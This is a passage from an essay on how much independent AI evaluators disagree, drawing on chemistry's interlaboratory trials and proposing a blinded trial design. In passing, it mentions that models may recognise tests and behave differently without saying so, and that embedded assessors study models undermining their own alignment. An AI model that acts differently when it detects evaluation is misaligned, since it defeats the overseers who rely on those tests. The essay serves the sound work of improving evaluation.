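*scBench-Long* (2026) has a smaller example, with 21 biology tasks and three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight tasks at least once with each of two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 solved one with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and six with the other, so Opus led by seven tasks or by two, depending on the scaffold. But the difference may be partly luck. If a task counts as solved only when most attempts succeed, GPT-5.4 solved one with Codex and none with the other scaffold.

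Even if the model affects scores more than the scaffold does, a comparison of two models with one scaffold may not hold with another. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variance in scores into parts for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs. It shows that whether scores vary more between models or between scaffolds depends only on the two average effects, so the interaction could be small or large in either case. An evaluator can estimate the interaction by running both models with several scaffolds and measuring how much the gap between the models' scores changes.

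### A counterpart to concentration

Across very different analyses, the Horwitz function predicts how much laboratories will disagree from a single number, the concentration. For AI evaluators, the nearest counterpart to concentration is the rate at which a model does something, such as leaking a password. Rare behaviours are hard to measure, as trace contaminants are.

Despite the resemblance, the numbers differ. If a behaviour has probability p and an evaluator runs N independent trials, the relative standard deviation of the measured rate is √((1 − p)/(pN)). The table compares this value for 1,000 trials with the value the Horwitz function gives for a mass fraction equal to p (author's own calculations).

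| Rate or mass fraction | Sampling error with 1,000 trials | Horwitz function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5.7% |

Sampling error grows 32-fold from the top row to the bottom, while the Horwitz function grows about 2.5-fold. Two evaluators who run their own trials will disagree by at least this sampling error, even with identical setups. Each would need about 310,000 trials to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 5.7%. Chemists rarely face this problem, because even a trace of a substance contains an enormous number of atoms.

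Grading errors should make disagreement grow even faster. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of trials, and a judge model detects every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. The evaluator will report a rate of 1.1%. Another evaluator, whose judge wrongly flags only 0.5%, will report 0.6% (author's own calculations). Both figures consist mostly of false alarms, and the difference between them comes entirely from the judges. Contamination has a similar effect in trace analysis.

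A model's average score is not much use for predicting how much evaluators will disagree about it, because the relationship depends so much on the scoring rule. *Harness-Bench* (2026) measured how much each model's results varied across seven scaffolds. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between average score and spread. On another, which counted only tasks with full credit, the correlation was +0.16.

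The Horwitz numbers therefore do not transfer to AI evaluation. A predicted standard deviation of 4% at a concentration of 1% does not predict how much evaluators will disagree about a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and evaluators have no equivalent of the HorRat. They could look for their own curve by collecting results from many comparisons, as Horwitz did. But his successors had more than 7,000 observations, while the database that Reuel and colleagues studied has 181 groups of comparable scores from more than one organisation.

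### Objections

Software can be copied exactly, whereas no two chemists perform an extraction in exactly the same way. This is a good reason to expect shared code to work much better than a shared written method does in chemistry, but a weaker reason to expect agreement in practice. The code does not include the provider's computers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that the way a provider batches requests can also change the answers.

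Evaluators may also have good reasons not to copy one another. The same guidance says that scoring should always be comparable, but that an evaluator trying to measure a model's best performance may need a prompt suited to that model. A copied test also reproduces the original's faults.

Another objection is that an AI model is less stable than milk powder. A developer can change a model without changing its name, though evaluators can avoid this problem by agreeing on a fixed version. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently is harder to deal with. The Network's guidance warns that cues in the input can cause this, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If two evaluators' tests contain different cues, recognition adds to their disagreement, which strengthens the prediction. If the cues are the same, both results shift together, and comparing them will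 not reveal the shift.

The most serious objection is that evaluators also share tools, and therefore errors. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* describes a fault in a popular package's version of BBQ. The code relied on certain answers always being in the same positions, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset arranged differently. Every evaluator who ran that code on that dataset would have made the same error.

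Shi and colleagues looked for broken tasks among those that leading models usually failed. Reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four tasks from one benchmark, the software never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time. Evaluators using that version of the benchmark would all have agreed that no model could do the tasks.

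Shared judge models may have a similar effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that sharing a judge model predicted similar results better than being meant to measure the same concept. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong models graded the same pairs of medical answers, each an original and a version with an added error. All three agreed on whether the original scored higher, lower or the same for only about 38% of the pairs (author's own calculation). Evaluators who all used the recommended grader would not see this disagreement.

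Shared tools could reduce or even remove the predicted disagreement without making any evaluator's score more accurate. As with dark uncertainty, the spread between evaluators is only a lower limit on the error that their error bars leave out.

Finally, there are few AI evaluators, whereas the Horwitz curve describes a large population of laboratories. This makes the evaluator effect hard to estimate, but the effect could still be large. If nearly every capable evaluator took part in a study, the results would describe that group well, even if they did not apply to evaluators that enter the field later.

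### A trial to measure the effect

A trial modelled on the IUPAC protocol could measure how large the evaluator effect is. The design proposed here uses ten evaluators, two more than the protocol's minimum, in case some drop out. They test six models, one more than the protocol's minimum number of materials. The organiser runs every model behind a single interface and gives each model two code names, so each evaluator tests twelve apparent models without knowing which are duplicates. The organiser would have to stop models from giving their real names when asked.

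The trial has two tests, one of 2,000 multiple-choice questions and one of 200 agent tasks, and three rounds:

1. **Separate code.** Evaluators receive a written protocol and write their own software. They report each score with an uncertainty meant to cover the result another competent evaluator would get.
2. **Shared code.** Everyone runs the organiser's software.
3. **After debugging.** Evaluators compare their records, correct their own software and use it on new tests of the same kind.

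The order matters because the organiser's code would show evaluators how to resolve the choices the first round leaves open. Evaluators should not see one another's results before reporting their own, or be able to withdraw a score afterwards.

The organiser should also include a reference sample. This could be a program that stands in for a model and returns prepared answers, some in awkward formats. Exactly 1,400 of the answers would be correct, so the right score on the multiple-choice test would be 70%. Any other score would point to an error in parsing or grading, even if every evaluator made the same error.

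The organiser can analyse the results using the decomposition in *MedicalHarness*, with evaluators in place of scaffolds. Blind duplicates give the repeatability, each evaluator's average offset gives the evaluator effect, and the remainder is the interaction between evaluator and model. With ten evaluators, an estimated effect of 3 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 5.5 points. The interaction would be estimated more precisely, with an interval from about 17% below the estimate to 26% above it. If the true standard deviation were 3 points with separate code and 1 point with shared code, the trial would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting the difference (author's own calculations).

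The main argument could also fail this test. If evaluators stated the ordinary standard error as their uncertainty, a Birge ratio above about 1.4 in the first round would show that they disagreed by more than their error bars. An evaluator effect of 3 points should give a ratio of about 2.7 on the multiple-choice test. A ratio near 1 would mean that the effect was small or that the evaluators had made very similar choices.

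Computing costs need not be prohibitive. The agent tasks would take 72,000 attempts over the three rounds. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on about 318,000 attempts, or roughly a dollar each. At that rate, the agent tasks would cost about $70,000, excluding staff time (author's own calculation).

Existing plans come close to such a trial, but none includes one. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by AISI, the British institute that coordinates the Network, says that members will next agree on further best practices, especially for testing agents. It does not mention an interlaboratory trial. An earlier AISI post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, records agreement that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. Reuel and colleagues mention planned "shared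 task exercises" and contact with government institutes, but do not describe a design.

### Possible participants

The outside assessors now working inside two leading developers could take part in a trial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Without Hugging Face, that makes six organisations, so adding two government institutes would meet the trial's minimum of eight.

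Transluce and Apollo Research are studying different questions, so their current assignments will not show how much evaluators disagree. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. To measure disagreement, someone would have to give both teams the same test.

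Access of this kind would help a trial, because assessors could be sure they were all testing the same version of a model. But assessors who rely on one developer's computers and software may share that developer's errors, so the trial should include some who work outside the company.

Publishing the results could be difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A trial on public models would largely avoid this problem. For unreleased models, the organiser could publish only the standard deviations, which would show how much the evaluators disagreed without revealing how well any model performed.
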